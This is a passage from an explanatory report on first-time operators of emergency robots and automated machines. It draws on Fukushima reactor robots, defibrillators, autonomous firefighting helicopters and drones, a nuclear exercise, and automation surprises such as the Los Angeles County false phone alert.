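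Much of the skill S.H. had gained in nearly two months of driving robots did not carry over to another machine, the Warrior. It used the same kind of computer and controller as the PackBot, and S.H. had no trouble with the buttons on the first day. Four days later, on the stairs of a ruined office, the Warrior slipped, slid down out of control and punched a hole in the wall. It was far heavier than the PackBot, had a different centre of gravity and could not stop halfway up the stairs as a PackBot could.

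The contractors' greatest advantage was knowing the buildings. S.H. explains that the TEPCO employees on the job all came from headquarters and did not know the structures well, while the contractors knew roughly where each pipe and cable ran. They could picture the rooms from a flat diagram. This mattered because the robot's compass became unreliable indoors and its camera showed little.

Local staff did not always cooperate. On 23 June a truck driver from the headquarters of S.H.'s company moved the traffic cones that protected a robot's communication cable and drove over it two or three times, despite requests to stop. The link cut out each time. If the cable had broken, two robots would have been stuck in a highly radioactive area.

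### How the first Quince was lost

Quince was a Japanese rescue robot, built by the Chiba Institute of Technology and its partners, that could climb the steep stairs inside the reactor buildings. Its developers knew that novices might drive it. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they simplified the software, adding one button that collected every sensor reading at once, and replaced a movable camera with one that had no moving parts. TEPCO's employees were to drive Quince, while contractors, who knew the building better, carried it, set it up and helped to navigate.

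The first mission, on 24 June, was to lower a water gauge into the flooded basement of Reactor 2. Quince failed because the gauge's cable did not run smoothly off its roller. S.H. noted that workers from another company had installed a gauge by hand, which was faster and exposed them to little radiation. Quince did better on later missions, which included sampling dust and inspecting a cooling system.

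On 20 October, Quince climbed to the fifth floor of Reactor 2 and photographed the area around the fuel pool. On the way down, its communication cable snagged and it lost contact on the third floor. Nuclear Engineering International reported that TEPCO had measured radiation of 40 millisieverts per hour there during the mission. Quince was still stranded the following August.

There is little evidence that the driver's inexperience was to blame. Quince had been in service for four months, and nobody has shown that an expert would have freed the cable. The developers responded mostly by changing the machine. Their list of lessons in fuRo's *Quinceによる福島原発対応 Ver2* includes a fully automatic cable reel, simpler controls, on-screen warnings, and a second robot that could restore the link to a stranded one and bring it back. The next two Quinces had the automatic reel, which relieved the operator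 of managing the cable, a job that a second person had done by hand at the World Trade Center.

### Whether training local staff was a mistake

Hager and colleagues argue that TEPCO should not have trained its own people, but they cite no study to support this and do not say what went wrong. Murphy, who helped organise the workshop, also belongs to CRASAR, so she knows the expert-crew arrangement well but is not a neutral judge of it.

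Training local staff accounts for only part of the month between the donation and the first entry. The manufacturer's course and TEPCO's own practice took less than three weeks in total, and the trained operators then apparently waited several days. Scientific American's *Robot measures radiation at Fukishima Daiichi site, verdict unclear* attributes the delay to radiation and heat that might have stopped the robots from working. An expert crew would have faced the same conditions and would also have needed permission to work at the plant, which iRobot's engineers did not have.

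The dates therefore suggest that experts could have been ready almost three weeks sooner, but they don't show whether TEPCO would have sent them in. Whether three weeks matter depends on the emergency. At the World Trade Center, the search for survivors was over after ten days, so a course of that length would have ended too late to help. At Fukushima, the robots were needed for years, and people who learned to drive them in April were still driving them and teaching others in June.

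The diaries are good evidence that people who worked in a building can guide a robot through it better than outsiders can. S.H. gives specific reasons, and TEPCO used the contractors as navigators even when its own employees drove. But TEPCO's staff from headquarters did not know the buildings either. An agency that trains its own employees may not be training people who know the site, and at Fukushima those people mostly worked for other firms.

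The missions are better evidence of the contractors' driving skill than the diaries are. S.H. thought that few people anywhere could handle the robots so well, perhaps not even at the companies that made them, but had never seen iRobot's best drivers do the same job. Both PackBots made repeated trips into the reactors and were still in use at the plant long after Quince was lost. This shows that contractors could learn to do the work, but not whether experts would have done it sooner or better.

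The two judgements may also concern different people. Hager and colleagues discuss the TEPCO employees whom iRobot taught in March and April. S.H. took up the work in late April. It is unclear who taught the contractors or whether any of them had attended the original course. Even if the first course was a poor use of time, handing the robots to contractors may have been a good decision.

Robot specialists who wrote about the Fukushima response put more weight on organisation than on driving the robots. *Emergency response by robots to Fukushima‐Daiichi accident* (Kawatsuma, Fukushima and Okada, 2012) counts the lack of an emergency organisation and of a plan for operating robots among the main lessons. Japan had developed robots for nuclear disasters after a fatal accident in 1999, but they could not work when needed in 2011. *Remote-Controlled Technology and Robot Technology for Accident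 Response and Decommissioning of Fukushima* (Asama, 2021) reports that TEPCO could not keep track of which robots existed or where to get them, while the people who built robots did not know what the plant needed. Robotics researchers had to set up a task force to exchange this information after the accident had begun. Neither an expert crew nor a short course for local staff would have solved this information problem.

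### An expert crew at a German chemical plant

In a recent emergency in Germany, an expert crew worked with someone who knew the site. Two weeks after a fire at a chemical plant in November 2024, the company found an explosive, shock-sensitive gas in a damaged reactor. Someone had to open a valve so that workers could flood the reactor with a gas to make the contents safe, but turning the valve might set off an explosion. *Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) describes how a robotics task force opened the valve from more than 200 m away.

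Researchers from the Technical University of Darmstadt drove the ground robot, and the emergency services flew drones. The drivers knew their robot, but the building, the valve and the tool they ended up using were new to them. They met the plant's crisis team on the morning of the mission, then rehearsed on a similar valve in another building. The robot could reach the valve only by propping itself up on its flippers, which might have tipped it over, so the plant's workshop made an arm extension ending in a loop of metal rope, which could catch the lever even if the driver's aim was slightly off.

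People carried the robot up the narrow stairs, and the drive to the valve took about 10 minutes. A member of the plant's crisis team watched the robot's pictures with the drivers, confirmed which reactor they were looking at and helped them find the right valve. The robot opened it, and a drone outside filmed a flow meter that showed the gas going in. Lichtenfeld and colleagues say this local guide shortened the mission and helped it succeed.

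The work was divided as at Fukushima, where contractors navigated for TEPCO's drivers, except that here the drivers were experts. Because the guide already knew the plant and the drivers knew the controls, they needed a conversation and a shared screen instead of weeks of training. Burke's borderline result on sharing the robot's view gives some support to this approach.

The experts had to leave behind much of what they had built. Their research group had developed a box of sensors and software that could map surroundings and help with driving, but it was not sealed against acid and water, and it needed a Wi-Fi link that they could not set up over that distance in time. They drove by hand, using the three cameras that the manufacturer had fitted, so the job required a crew that could work without its most advanced software. They had also planned to fly a drone indoors for a second view but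 gave up because its radio signal could not get through the building.

Lichtenfeld and colleagues were members of the task force, so this is another account by participants. It also covers a single success and does not show that the plant's own fire brigade would have failed with the same robot and a day's training. But a mistake could have caused an explosion, and beginners are slowest and least consistent in their first few attempts. It makes sense to use an experienced driver for a single short, critical task.

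### Operators trained before the emergency

Another arrangement is a standing unit of people who belong to the emergency service or the plant and train on the robots between emergencies, so they should know both the machines and the organisation. Setting one up can take a long time. In Firehouse's *Fire Departments Considering a Robotics Program Benefit from Lessons Learned by FDNY* (2026), Michael Leo describes a 14-year process of adopting drones and ground robots at the New York City Fire Department, the largest in the United States.

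The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) has a unit of this kind for accidents at its own nuclear sites. It recruits operators from those sites, so many of them should know the buildings they would work in. JAEA's *Operating Robots Entering the Accident Site on Behalf of a Person* (2021) describes the unit's training course, which is open to people with no knowledge of robots. Beginners watch the robot directly while they learn to drive it, cross obstacles and pick things up. At the next level they see only what its camera shows, as they would after an accident. This is much harder because distance is difficult to judge from a flat picture.

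By April 2021, 24 people had taken the training. They practise only once or twice a year, and each session begins with a review of the last one. JAEA does not report how well they drive after six or twelve months away from the controls, and an agency would need to know this before relying on such a unit. One or two sessions a year might keep the basic controls familiar, but they leave little time to practise handling faults.

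A standing unit also helps only if it has the right robot. An accident may call for a machine that nobody in the unit has used, and even a capable driver can be a beginner on an unfamiliar machine, as happened with the Warrior. The unit might then need a visiting expert after all, or a machine that is much easier to learn, like the helicopter that people have commanded after about an hour's training.

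## Dividing decisions between the machine and a first-time operator

People can learn to command that helicopter in about an hour because its software works the controls. They only choose where it should go and what it should do there. The designer of any machine for first-time operators must decide how much of the job to leave to the person. The person doesn't have to learn the tasks the software takes over, but may also be unable to see them being done.

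### Movements, tasks and goals

An operator can command a machine's movements, give it tasks, or set it a goal and let it work out the tasks. The table uses the example of a helicopter that drops water on fires from a hanging bucket.

| The operator commands | Example | Skills the operator needs | What becomes hard to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movements | Climb, turn left, release the water now | Flying, judging wind and distance, timing the drop | Little, since the operator decides each movement |
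| Tasks | Fill the bucket at that tank, then drop the water on this fire | Choosing suitable tasks and putting them in order | How the software chose the route, the height and the moment of release |
| A goal | Find and put out any fire in this area | Setting the goal and its limits, and knowing when to stop the machine | Which fires the software found, which it ignored, and why |

If the water misses the fire, a pilot who released it by hand probably knows whether they were late. An operator who only chose the task can't tell whether the software misjudged the wind or the fire's location, so they don't know whether to try again or stop. If the operator sets only a goal, a fire that the software overlooked may never appear on their screen.

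A machine that is easy to command can therefore be hard to supervise. How much this matters depends on how often the machine is wrong and what happens when it is. The best evidence on both comes from a medical device.

### The automated external defibrillator

An automated external defibrillator is a portable device, common in airports and offices, for treating people whose hearts have suddenly stopped pumping. When someone switches it on, a recorded voice tells them to stick two pads on the patient's chest and then stand clear. The device measures the heart's electrical activity through the pads and checks for a rhythm that a shock can correct, mainly ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart muscle quivers instead of pumping. If it finds one, a semiautomatic model tells the operator to press a button, and a fully automatic model gives the shock itself. If it doesn't, it won't give a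 shock even if the operator presses the button.

This is almost the reverse of teleoperation. The operator does the physical work, and the device makes the medical judgement, which a beginner could not make.

The software's judgement is imperfect, but its errors tend to be on the safe side. BestBETs' *The Use of Automatic External Defibrillators in Children*, a short evidence review, reports one test on children's heart rhythms. The software recommended a shock for 96% of cases of ventricular fibrillation, but for only 71% of cases of rapid ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm. It never recommended an unnecessary shock, so a frightened bystander is unlikely to shock someone who has merely fainted. A patient may die if the software misses a needed shock, but is no worse off than without the device, provided that someone continues chest compressions.

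A 1999 study in *Circulation* compared schoolchildren with professionals in a simulated cardiac arrest. The children took 90 seconds on average to complete a defibrillation and the paramedics took 67, according to Clinica's *AEDs (automated external defibrillators) found to be child friendly*. CBS News reported that the 15 children, all sixth graders, first received brief instructions on how to remove and place the pads, which Clinica says took one minute. The children were about a third slower than the paramedics, but 23 seconds is little compared with the minutes an ambulance usually takes to arrive.

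Slightly more teaching seems to help. Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005), in *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, tested 236 medical students in their first week of study. The students did better after some general instruction than before it, although they would probably have improved on a second attempt anyway.

The Public Access Defibrillation trial, reported in 2004, measured whether patients survived, which simulations cannot show. It covered 993 places in North America, such as shopping centres and apartment blocks. Volunteers at some sites learned only cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), while those at the others also learned to use a defibrillator and had one at hand. At the sites with defibrillators, 30 of the 128 people who had a cardiac arrest survived to leave hospital (23%), compared with 15 of 107 at the other sites (14%). The difference was statistically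 significant (p = 0.03) and amounts to roughly one more survivor for every 11 arrests.

Those volunteers had taken a course, so a 2002 study of defibrillators on public display at Chicago's airports is better evidence about people with no preparation. Over two years, bystanders and staff revived 11 people in ventricular fibrillation, and in six of these cases the rescuer had no training or experience with the device. Three of those six rescuers had medical degrees, though, so they already knew about this kind of emergency.

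Beginners have most trouble with the steps that the device leaves to them. In *Can Mobile Videocall Assist Laypersons' Use of Automated External Defibrillators*, 90 young adults, most of whom had taken a CPR course, used a defibrillator on a mannequin. Those working alone were slow to switch it on and did not place the pads properly. Those guided by video call did better than those who had a voice call or no help.

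The prompts also cover only part of the rescue. *The impact of drone delivery of an automated external defibrillator* describes a simulation in which 12 volunteers treated a mannequin and collected a defibrillator delivered by drone. All of them gave a shock, on average 112 seconds after hearing that the device had arrived. But chest compressions stopped for an average of 110 seconds, while the British standard allows no more than 10. A second person could have continued the compressions, which take only a little training.

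The device also can't tell a small child from an adult, so the operator has to select a mode that suits a child. In *Impact of different methods to activate the pediatric mode*, Hansen, Løfgren and colleagues (2022) compared designs in which the operator changes the electrodes, inserts a key or presses a button. All three leave the decision to an operator who may not know it has to be made.

### Why disasters are harder

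This arrangement is possible because cardiac arrest has three features that are rarely found together in disaster work. The operator has one goal, to restore a working heartbeat. The machine presents one main hazard, shocking someone who should not be shocked. And the right decision depends on an electrical signal that the machine can measure directly.

| Job | Goal | Main hazards | What the machine can measure |
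|---|---|---|---|
| Treating a cardiac arrest | Restore a working heartbeat | A shock to the wrong person | The heart's rhythm |
| Searching the World Trade Center rubble | Find survivors, and later inspect the structure | Heat, unstable rubble, a trapped robot | No reliable sign of a survivor, because the hot rubble hid body heat |
| Inspecting the Fukushima reactors | Different on each mission | Stairs, debris, snagged cables, a robot that blocks the way for others | Radiation and temperature, but not whether a cable is about to catch |
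| Putting out a small wildfire | Stop the fire from spreading | Wind, power lines, people on the ground, other aircraft | Heat, which can also come from a fire that should be left alone |

Wildfire response comes closest to the defibrillator case, because a thermal camera can find a fire much as a defibrillator finds a dangerous heart rhythm. Companies are also trying hardest in this field to give the machine whole tasks or goals. But a helicopter can't default to doing nothing, as a defibrillator does when it withholds a shock, because it must keep flying whatever its software decides about the fire.

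### Wildfire helicopters, drones and robots

Most autonomous machines built to fight wildfires have not yet been used on one. Sikorsky, the helicopter maker, has fitted a Black Hawk with software called MATRIX that can fly it with or without a pilot. A second program, made by Rain, finds the fire and plans the water drop. Flying's *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstration Fights Fire With Precision* describes a demonstration in Connecticut in October 2024. Someone commanded the helicopter from a tablet, and it put out a ring of burning gas three times in a row. The ring was 12 inches (30 cm) across, with flames no more than 6 inches high. Safety pilots sat in the cockpit but did not touch the controls until the helicopter had landed.

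In April 2025, the companies ran a harder test in the hills near Hesperia, California, where county firefighters lit piles of brush and gusts reached 30 knots. According to *Rain and Sikorsky Test Advanced Aerial Firefighting Technologies* (2025), a press release from Sikorsky's parent company, Lockheed Martin, an operator on the ground gave the helicopter tasks such as filling its bucket or searching for the fire. The software worked out the fire's size, the flight path and when to release the water. The helicopter flew a total of 24 hours over two weeks.

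The tests used prepared fires, with a large water tank less than a mile away. Lockheed Martin describes the firefighters as witnesses and does not identify the ground operator, so the tests are weak evidence about beginners. Safety pilots were aboard again, and the companies showed that the software could hand control to a pilot when conditions called for it. This form of variable autonomy relies on an expert in the cockpit. Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky and CAL FIRE Join Forces to Enhance Autonomous Aerial Firefighting Technologies* (2025) reports that pilots from three California fire agencies, who already knew how to fly but were new to the autonomy, later tried the helicopter and gave feedback.

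Local firefighters in Aspen, Colorado, will operate five drones from the start-up Seneca under a contract their department signed in February 2026. An operator directs the drones from an iPad, and they use infrared sensors to find their own way to a fire. Each carries 12 gallons (45 litres) of water, enough for about 60 gallons of foam. Aspen Public Radio's *AI-powered drones are swooping in to help fight wildfires around Aspen* (2026) reports that the fire chief wants them for small fires far from any road, which crews may need an hour or two to reach. Seneca's chief executive thinks the drones could get there in ten minutes.

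Seneca's *Partnering with the Best* said that Aspen would begin using the drones that summer. By November the staff were still in training, and Zander (2026), in *Aspen Fire to launch state-of-the-art fire drones*, gave 2027 as the earliest start date. EconoTimes' *Aspen's AI Firefighting Drone Trial Nears Wildfire Debut, but Results Remain Unproven* (2026) reports that the tests up to then had been on prescribed burns, which crews light to clear dry vegetation. The drones' effectiveness is still to be determined, according to WXXI News' *Testing the new generation of AI-enabled fire-extinguishing drones* (2026).

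The preparation takes this long because controlling the drones from an iPad is a small part of the operation. The crew has to refill the tanks and change batteries fast enough to keep one drone after another over the fire. They also need permission to fly over land that belongs to several authorities, which CBS News expected to take time. A simple interface doesn't shorten any of this work. The department had used other kinds of drone before and had advised Seneca for over a year, so its staff will know the system far better than a typical first-time operator does.

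Wind may limit the drones more than operators' lack of skill does. DroneXL (2026) points out that no firefighting aircraft could fly during the first 12 hours of the Palisades and Eaton fires near Los Angeles, and that the same winds would have grounded Seneca's drones. Operators would have to recognise such conditions before launch, unless the software prevents takeoff. *California Fire Department Orders Autonomous Firefighting Drones* (Ryan, 2026) reports that San Bernardino County, without waiting for Aspen's results, has ordered five suppression drones for use from 2027.

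In a contest in Alaska in June 2026, the finalists' machines were given a goal and left to carry it out. They had to find and put out test fires without human intervention, according to XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap*. XPRIZE's *Fighting Fire with Innovation* says they had ten minutes to do this in an area of 1,000 km² and had to leave decoy fires alone. If the area were a square, an aircraft waiting in the middle would be more than 22 km from each corner. Flying that far takes ten minutes at 134 km/h, even if the aircraft detects the fire at once. Such a deadline leaves almost no time for a person to approve each step. The decoys test whether the machine can tell a fire it should put out from another hot spot, such as a campfire, which an operator would otherwise have to judge.

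The Los Angeles Fire Department, by contrast, has used a robot at real fires since 2020. It is a tracked vehicle with a water cannon, and a firefighter drives it by remote control. Richard Diede explains in Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026) that the department values the robot most for letting crews fight a fire while staying out of places they might not survive.

| Machine | What it has worked on | Who directs it | Level of command |
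|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Black Hawk, 2024–2025 | A gas flame and brush piles, lit for the tests | A ground operator, with safety pilots aboard | Tasks |
| Aspen's drones, 2026 | Prescribed burns | Firefighters in training | Tasks, or movements if a remote pilot takes over |
| Alaska contest, 2026 | Test fires | Nobody during the attempt | A goal |
| Los Angeles robot, since 2020 | Real fires | Firefighters | Movements |

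Of the machines in the table, only the one a person drives has fought unplanned fires. It is also the oldest, so fire departments may need more time to try the others.

Mapping burned land with drones is seldom urgent. Weger (2026), *From air to algorithm*, describes US Forest Service pilots flying drones over the site of the Cameron Peak Fire, which began in August 2020 and burned more than 200,000 acres in Colorado. Their images train AI models to measure forest regrowth and identify where crews should replant. Nearly six years after the fire, the pilots can wait for good weather and repeat failed flights.

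### A soldier commands a Black Hawk

In the clearest example of a first-time operator in charge of a complex machine, a National Guard sergeant who was not a pilot operated an autonomous Black Hawk helicopter during Northern Strike, a military exercise in Michigan in August 2025. Lockheed Martin's *U.S. Soldier Becomes First to Plan and Execute Autonomous Black Hawk Missions* (2025) reports that the sergeant trained for less than an hour. A Sikorsky official put it at "maybe an hour" in Defense Daily's *Army Soldier Operates Sikorsky's Autonomous Black Hawk For First Time*.

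From a Coast Guard boat on Lake Huron, the sergeant used a tablet to plan and direct a supply flight from 70 nautical miles (130 km) away. He or she then had the helicopter fly oval circuits over the lake while soldiers on board made two parachute drops from different heights. In other parts of the exercise, the helicopter hovered while soldiers on the ground hooked loads beneath it, first a 2,900-pound (1,300 kg) water tank and then, six times, rocket launch tubes. A soldier riding in the helicopter also commanded a simulated medical evacuation, which ended with the patient being moved to a Black Hawk flown by a human pilot.

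The sergeant chose the tasks, and the software flew the helicopter. Holding a helicopter still above people attaching a heavy load is difficult even for a trained pilot, so the software greatly reduced the skill the job required. An hour was apparently enough to learn to give the orders when everything was working.

The Aviationist's *U.S. Soldier Takes Control of Autonomous Black Hawk During Northern Strike 25-2* (2025) attributes this entire account to the manufacturer, Sikorsky, and adds that it is unclear whether safety pilots were in the cockpit. If they were, they could have handled any fault, and the sergeant would not have needed to know how. Safety pilots were aboard in October 2024, when a Lockheed Martin executive in Washington commanded the same helicopter 300 miles away.

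Lockheed Martin reports no mechanical fault, bad weather or lost data link, and no test of how the sergeant would have responded to one. It does not say how many attempts failed or compare the sergeant with a pilot. The release describes 11 jobs: the supply flight, two parachute drops, seven hook-ups and the evacuation. Even if all of them succeeded at the first attempt, the sample is too small to rule out a failure rate too high for carrying patients. A system that failed on 24% of such jobs would still complete 11 in a row about one time in 20 (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05).

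*Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance* (Ryan, 2026) describes further test flights in Tennessee, which included autonomous landings, terrain following, and mission changes directed remotely. Sikorsky has also built the U-Hawk, a version with cargo doors in place of the cockpit. It has no room for a safety pilot, so the operator with the tablet may be the only person who could respond when something goes wrong. Before an agency gives that tablet to a beginner, someone should cut the data link in a test and watch what the helicopter and the beginner do.

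### Variable autonomy and a nuclear exercise

KHG, the emergency service founded by Germany's nuclear industry in 1977, still uses robots with no autonomous functions, so people control every movement. In *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response*, Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues (2022) describe a five-day exercise at KHG in which some of them trained as operators. These trainees were robotics researchers who knew about robots in general but were new to KHG's machines and to emergency work.

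The trainees first drove in an open area to learn the controls. As a warm-up, they steered a robot called Telemax out of a crowded warehouse and into a dim tent. There they used its arm to build a small slide from six wooden pieces and roll a steel ball down it. Telemax has wheels, flippers, four cameras and an arm with six joints. The operator switches between driving and arm modes on a touchscreen. A smaller robot followed with another camera so the trainees could see Telemax from outside.

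The main mission simulated an accident inside a nuclear plant. The operator had to catch a door handle with a wire loop on the robot's arm, then open the door by pulling with the arm while reversing the robot. Inside, beyond a steep ramp, they had to find an object the size of an AA battery, put it in a shielded container and close the lid. Then they had to drive the robot out and shut the door.

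The mission took about 65 minutes on average. Two of the three trainees needed help getting the robot out safely from a team member standing near it to watch for danger. In a real accident, radiation could have kept that person away, and the robot might have stayed inside. The trainees made many unnecessary movements as they tired. Chiou and colleagues found the work exceptionally stressful even though nothing was actually contaminated.

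Chiou and colleagues trace the difficulty to two of the demands in Murphy's model. Narrow and sometimes delayed camera images raised the perceptual demand, and working the arm by hand raised the task demand. Better cameras and maps would reduce the perceptual demand, but the operator would still have just as many joints to control. They therefore recommend variable autonomy, which lets the operator hand over the tiring parts of the work to the robot. For example, the robot might drive itself across a safe area while the operator studies the images, or work out how to grip an object. The operator could take back control for a delicate movement or an unforeseen problem.

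Chiou and colleagues also think responders would accept this more readily than full autonomy. Emergency services distrust technology that nobody has thoroughly evaluated, and operators have often controlled disaster robots manually even when the robots had some autonomous functions. KHG's professional operators told the researchers they wanted a careful, gradual introduction. It would make sense to begin with functions whose mistakes are easy to notice and undo, such as pointing a camera, and leave gripping radioactive objects until later. Crews would also have to use each function in routine work, as Murphy advises.

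The exercise is better evidence that the problem exists than that variable autonomy would solve it. It involved only three trainees, the researchers recorded their experiences through notes and informal conversations, and none of the robots had any autonomy. Several of the researchers also develop variable autonomy systems, so they are not neutral about them. The maze experiment by Chiou, Talha and Stolkin did use such a system, but it had no comparison group that drove entirely by hand.

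With variable autonomy, a beginner must also learn when to change modes. At Fukushima, the driver S.H. struggled to switch between driving and moving the arm while the robot was unsteady on the stairs. A robot with several levels of autonomy has even more modes. Software can do some of the switching, but people in the maze experiment were no faster when it did, and a machine that changes modes by itself can surprise its operator. A first-time operator may well do better with two clearly different modes than with five.

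### Does a simple interface only postpone the difficulty?

One objection to any machine that takes over part of the job is that the operator has little to do while it works, and so learns little. When the machine fails, the operator must suddenly do the hardest part, with less practice than if they had been driving all along.

The objection is partly right, and a little arithmetic shows where. Let e be the chance that something goes seriously wrong on a mission, through either the operator or the machine, and r the chance that the operator notices and corrects it in time. The chance of an uncorrected error is then

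h = e × (1 − r)

Giving higher-level commands usually lowers r, because the operator sees less and has practised less, but it can also lower e. The figures below are invented.

| Level of command and conditions | e | r | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movements, ordinary conditions | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Movements, difficult conditions | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| A goal, ordinary conditions | 3% | 10% | 2.7% |
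| A goal, difficult conditions | 30% | 10% | 27% |

As the objection predicts, an operator who only sets a goal does much worse in difficult conditions than one who commands every movement. But beginners who command every movement also make many errors on ordinary missions, as the trainees at KHG found. With these figures, setting a goal is safer overall unless more than about 38% of missions meet difficult conditions. A hospital's disinfection robot would probably stay well below that share, but a robot in a collapsed building might exceed it.

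The arithmetic treats all uncorrected errors as equally bad, but a designer can make some of them less harmful. When a defibrillator cannot find a rhythm to treat, it withholds the shock, and the operator only has to continue CPR. Other machines are also safest if they can do something harmless when they fail. A small drone can often land. A ground robot can stop, although it may then be lost for good, as the first Quince robot was at Fukushima. A helicopter with a patient on board can hover only until its fuel runs low.

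Where waiting is dangerous, the operator needs an expert within reach. Safety pilots had this role in the water-drop tests, as did the person standing near the robot at KHG. The expert can also be far away. DroneXL reports that a pilot in California flew one of Seneca's drones in Colorado in real time, and the video calls similarly helped beginners with a defibrillator. A local firefighter could give such a drone its tasks and leave the difficult flying to the distant pilot. But disasters often break connections, and without one the firefighter would have to work out alone what the drone is doing and whether to interfere.

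## When the machine does something the operator did not expect

When a machine behaves oddly, its operator has to work out why before deciding whether to interfere. Researchers who study aircraft cockpits use the term "automation surprise" for machine behavior that the operator did not expect or cannot explain. In *Automation surprises*, Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997) apply it to airline crews surprised by something the autopilot did or failed to do.

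Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, describe how such a surprise develops. It starts with a setting or mode that the operator has forgotten, mistaken for another or never noticed. A mode is a configuration that changes how the machine responds to the same command, and some machines change modes by themselves. The machine acts on that setting while the operator expects something else. In aviation, the crew starts looking for the cause only after the aircraft does something visibly wrong, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and the search uses up time they may need to recover.

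The crews rarely noticed the mistake from their displays, even though these usually showed the current mode as a small code. One pilot said that changes could go unnoticed "unless you stare at it." Woods and Sarter conclude that surprises are most likely when the machine acts without having just received a command, the operator doesn't fully understand it, and it gives little indication of what it is doing or will do next.

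The pilots were professionals, and Woods and Sarter credit their expertise with keeping most surprises harmless. A first-time operator lacks that expertise and has many more gaps in understanding. Airline training managers told the researchers that the most important thing for pilots to learn was when to switch the automation off. An hour's training could include that, but knowing when to switch it off only helps if the machine is safe without it.

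### A leftover setting at Kilauea

The drone pilots at the Kilauea eruption in 2018 were experts too. On 17 May, one of them started a program that flies a drone along a planned route and takes pictures. The drone hovered below its working height and took no pictures. Murphy reports that the pilot eventually found the reason in a configuration menu, where an altitude limit from an earlier flight in the continental United States was still in force. Once the pilot changed the limit, the program worked.

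The drone had followed its settings. The pilot expected it to climb because the flight plan required it, but a limit in those settings overrode the plan. The pilot could see only a hovering drone, which could equally have meant a bad sensor, a lost satellite signal or a fault in the program.

The fatigue that Murphy blames may explain why the pilot forgot the limit and was slow to find it, but not why the pilot had to search for it. The software had both numbers, so it could have compared them and displayed the conflict.

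Murphy does not give the old limit. Suppose it was 120 m (400 ft), the usual ceiling for small drones in the United States, and the new flight needed 300 m (1,000 ft), the height to which the crew could fly at Kilauea. A message like this would have ended the confusion:

> The aircraft is holding at 120 m, the altitude limit saved on an earlier flight, but this flight needs 300 m. After checking the height allowed here, you can change the limit in Settings or lower the flight plan.

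The message covers what the drone is doing and why, where the setting came from, and what the pilot can do about it. It would be even more useful before take-off, when the pilot loads the plan. It should not offer a single button that raises the limit, because a tired pilot would probably press it, and the limit may be there to keep the drone away from crewed aircraft.

This surprise caused only a delay, because a hovering drone does little harm while its battery lasts. The next case affected almost everyone in a county of 10 million people.

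### The county-wide alert in Los Angeles

At 3:56 pm on 9 January 2025, with several large wildfires burning, emergency staff in Los Angeles County sent a mobile phone alert about a new one, the Kenneth Fire. They meant the alert for residents of Calabasas, Agoura Hills and part of West Hills, but according to Los Angeles County's *Emergency Alert Sent in Error* (2025), it went to nearly 10 million people in the county and to some in neighbouring counties.

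The county used Genasys ALERT, a program in which staff choose the zones to warn on a map and write the message. The program passes both to a federal gateway, which forwards them to the mobile phone companies. The staff chose the right zones, but the outline of the area never reached the gateway's channel for phone alerts. The program gave staff no warning that the outline was missing or that the alert would go to the whole county, according to *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025), from the office of a Los Angeles-area congressman who investigated the alert.

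Los Angeles County (2025) wrote in a letter to Garcia that it was not aware of anything unusual on the screen while staff prepared and sent the message. Staff discovered the error only after the public had received the alert, much as pilots discover a wrong mode from the aircraft's movement. Greater expertise would hardly have helped, since an expert would have looked at the same screen.

Garcia's office, which investigated the error, attributes it to a software failure. Genasys, the vendor, denies this and blames a disruption in the local network. It says that the operator set up the alert correctly and that the alert went to the right area on every other channel. But its chief executive told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that the company had never managed to reproduce the error and that he did not know whether the software was responsible. Even if the network lost the outline, the program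 still sent a message with no target area, and someone had designed the system to treat a missing area as the whole county.

Staff cancelled the alert after 2 minutes 47 seconds and sent a corrected message about 20 minutes later. Cancelling should have stopped the alert from reaching more phones, but it could not remove it from phones that already had it. CBS News' *Company behind incorrect evacuation alert in Los Angeles* reports that some residents received a follow-up telling them to disregard the false alert, but that copies of it kept arriving later that day and on Friday.

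These repeats were a second surprise and took longer to resolve. The county could see no active alerts in its own system or the federal one. Officials texted each other photographs of the notifications to work out what was happening, and one emailed a general mailbox at the federal communications regulator, according to Good Morning America. The first explanation was that phone towers were sending stored messages as their power came back. Garcia's office later rejected this and blamed overloaded networks, alerts that stayed active too long and the lack of a unique identifier that phones could use to detect duplicates.

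The program was new to the staff. Associated Press' *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025), citing an outside review by the consulting firm McChrystal Group, reports that the county signed the contract in November 2024 and that only four people had trained on the program when the fires began. Firehouse's *Did L.A. County's New Emergency Alert System Hurt Response?*, originally a Los Angeles Times story, reports from records of archived alerts that the county sent its first test alert on 18 November and began using the program about three weeks later. On the first night of the fires, one official who had never sent a real emergency alert with the program sent every alert for three fires over 12 hours. The head of the emergency office said that everyone who used the program had trained on it, but would not say how much.

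Riverside County, by contrast, ran the same program alongside its old one for about a year, simulating each real alert in the new one. Monterey County also tested the program for a long time and found a fault that stopped staff from sending an alert at all. Longer testing finds faults like that but can miss rare ones, as an operator's practice runs can. If a fault affects one alert in 100, a county that sends 200 test alerts still has a 13% chance of never seeing it. Los Angeles sent dozens of phone alerts correctly during the fires, so a year of testing might not have revealed the fault that occurred there.

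The McChrystal review is little help on this point. Los Angeles County's (2025) summary of the findings mentions a clear gap in the transition from the old program to the new one but adds that it did not appear to cause significant problems. KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency* points out that the review left out the mistaken alert. One official explained that the review covered only the Palisades and Eaton fires.

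ProPublica found that nine of 11 completed reviews of major disasters identified poor training or planning for sending alerts as a key problem. Poor training could have mattered on the first night in Los Angeles, when people in western Altadena received no evacuation order until nearly 3:30 am, but nobody has shown that the program or the official's inexperience was to blame. The false alert two days later went out even though the operator did everything right.

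### Updating software during a response

A software update can change a machine without any choice by its operator, unlike the old setting at Kilauea, which a pilot had chosen. During Hurricane Harvey in 2017, a drone manufacturer issued a mandatory update that introduced a dangerous bug. Murphy mentions the incident in one sentence, without naming the manufacturer or describing what the bug did, so the account doesn't establish how much harm the bug caused.

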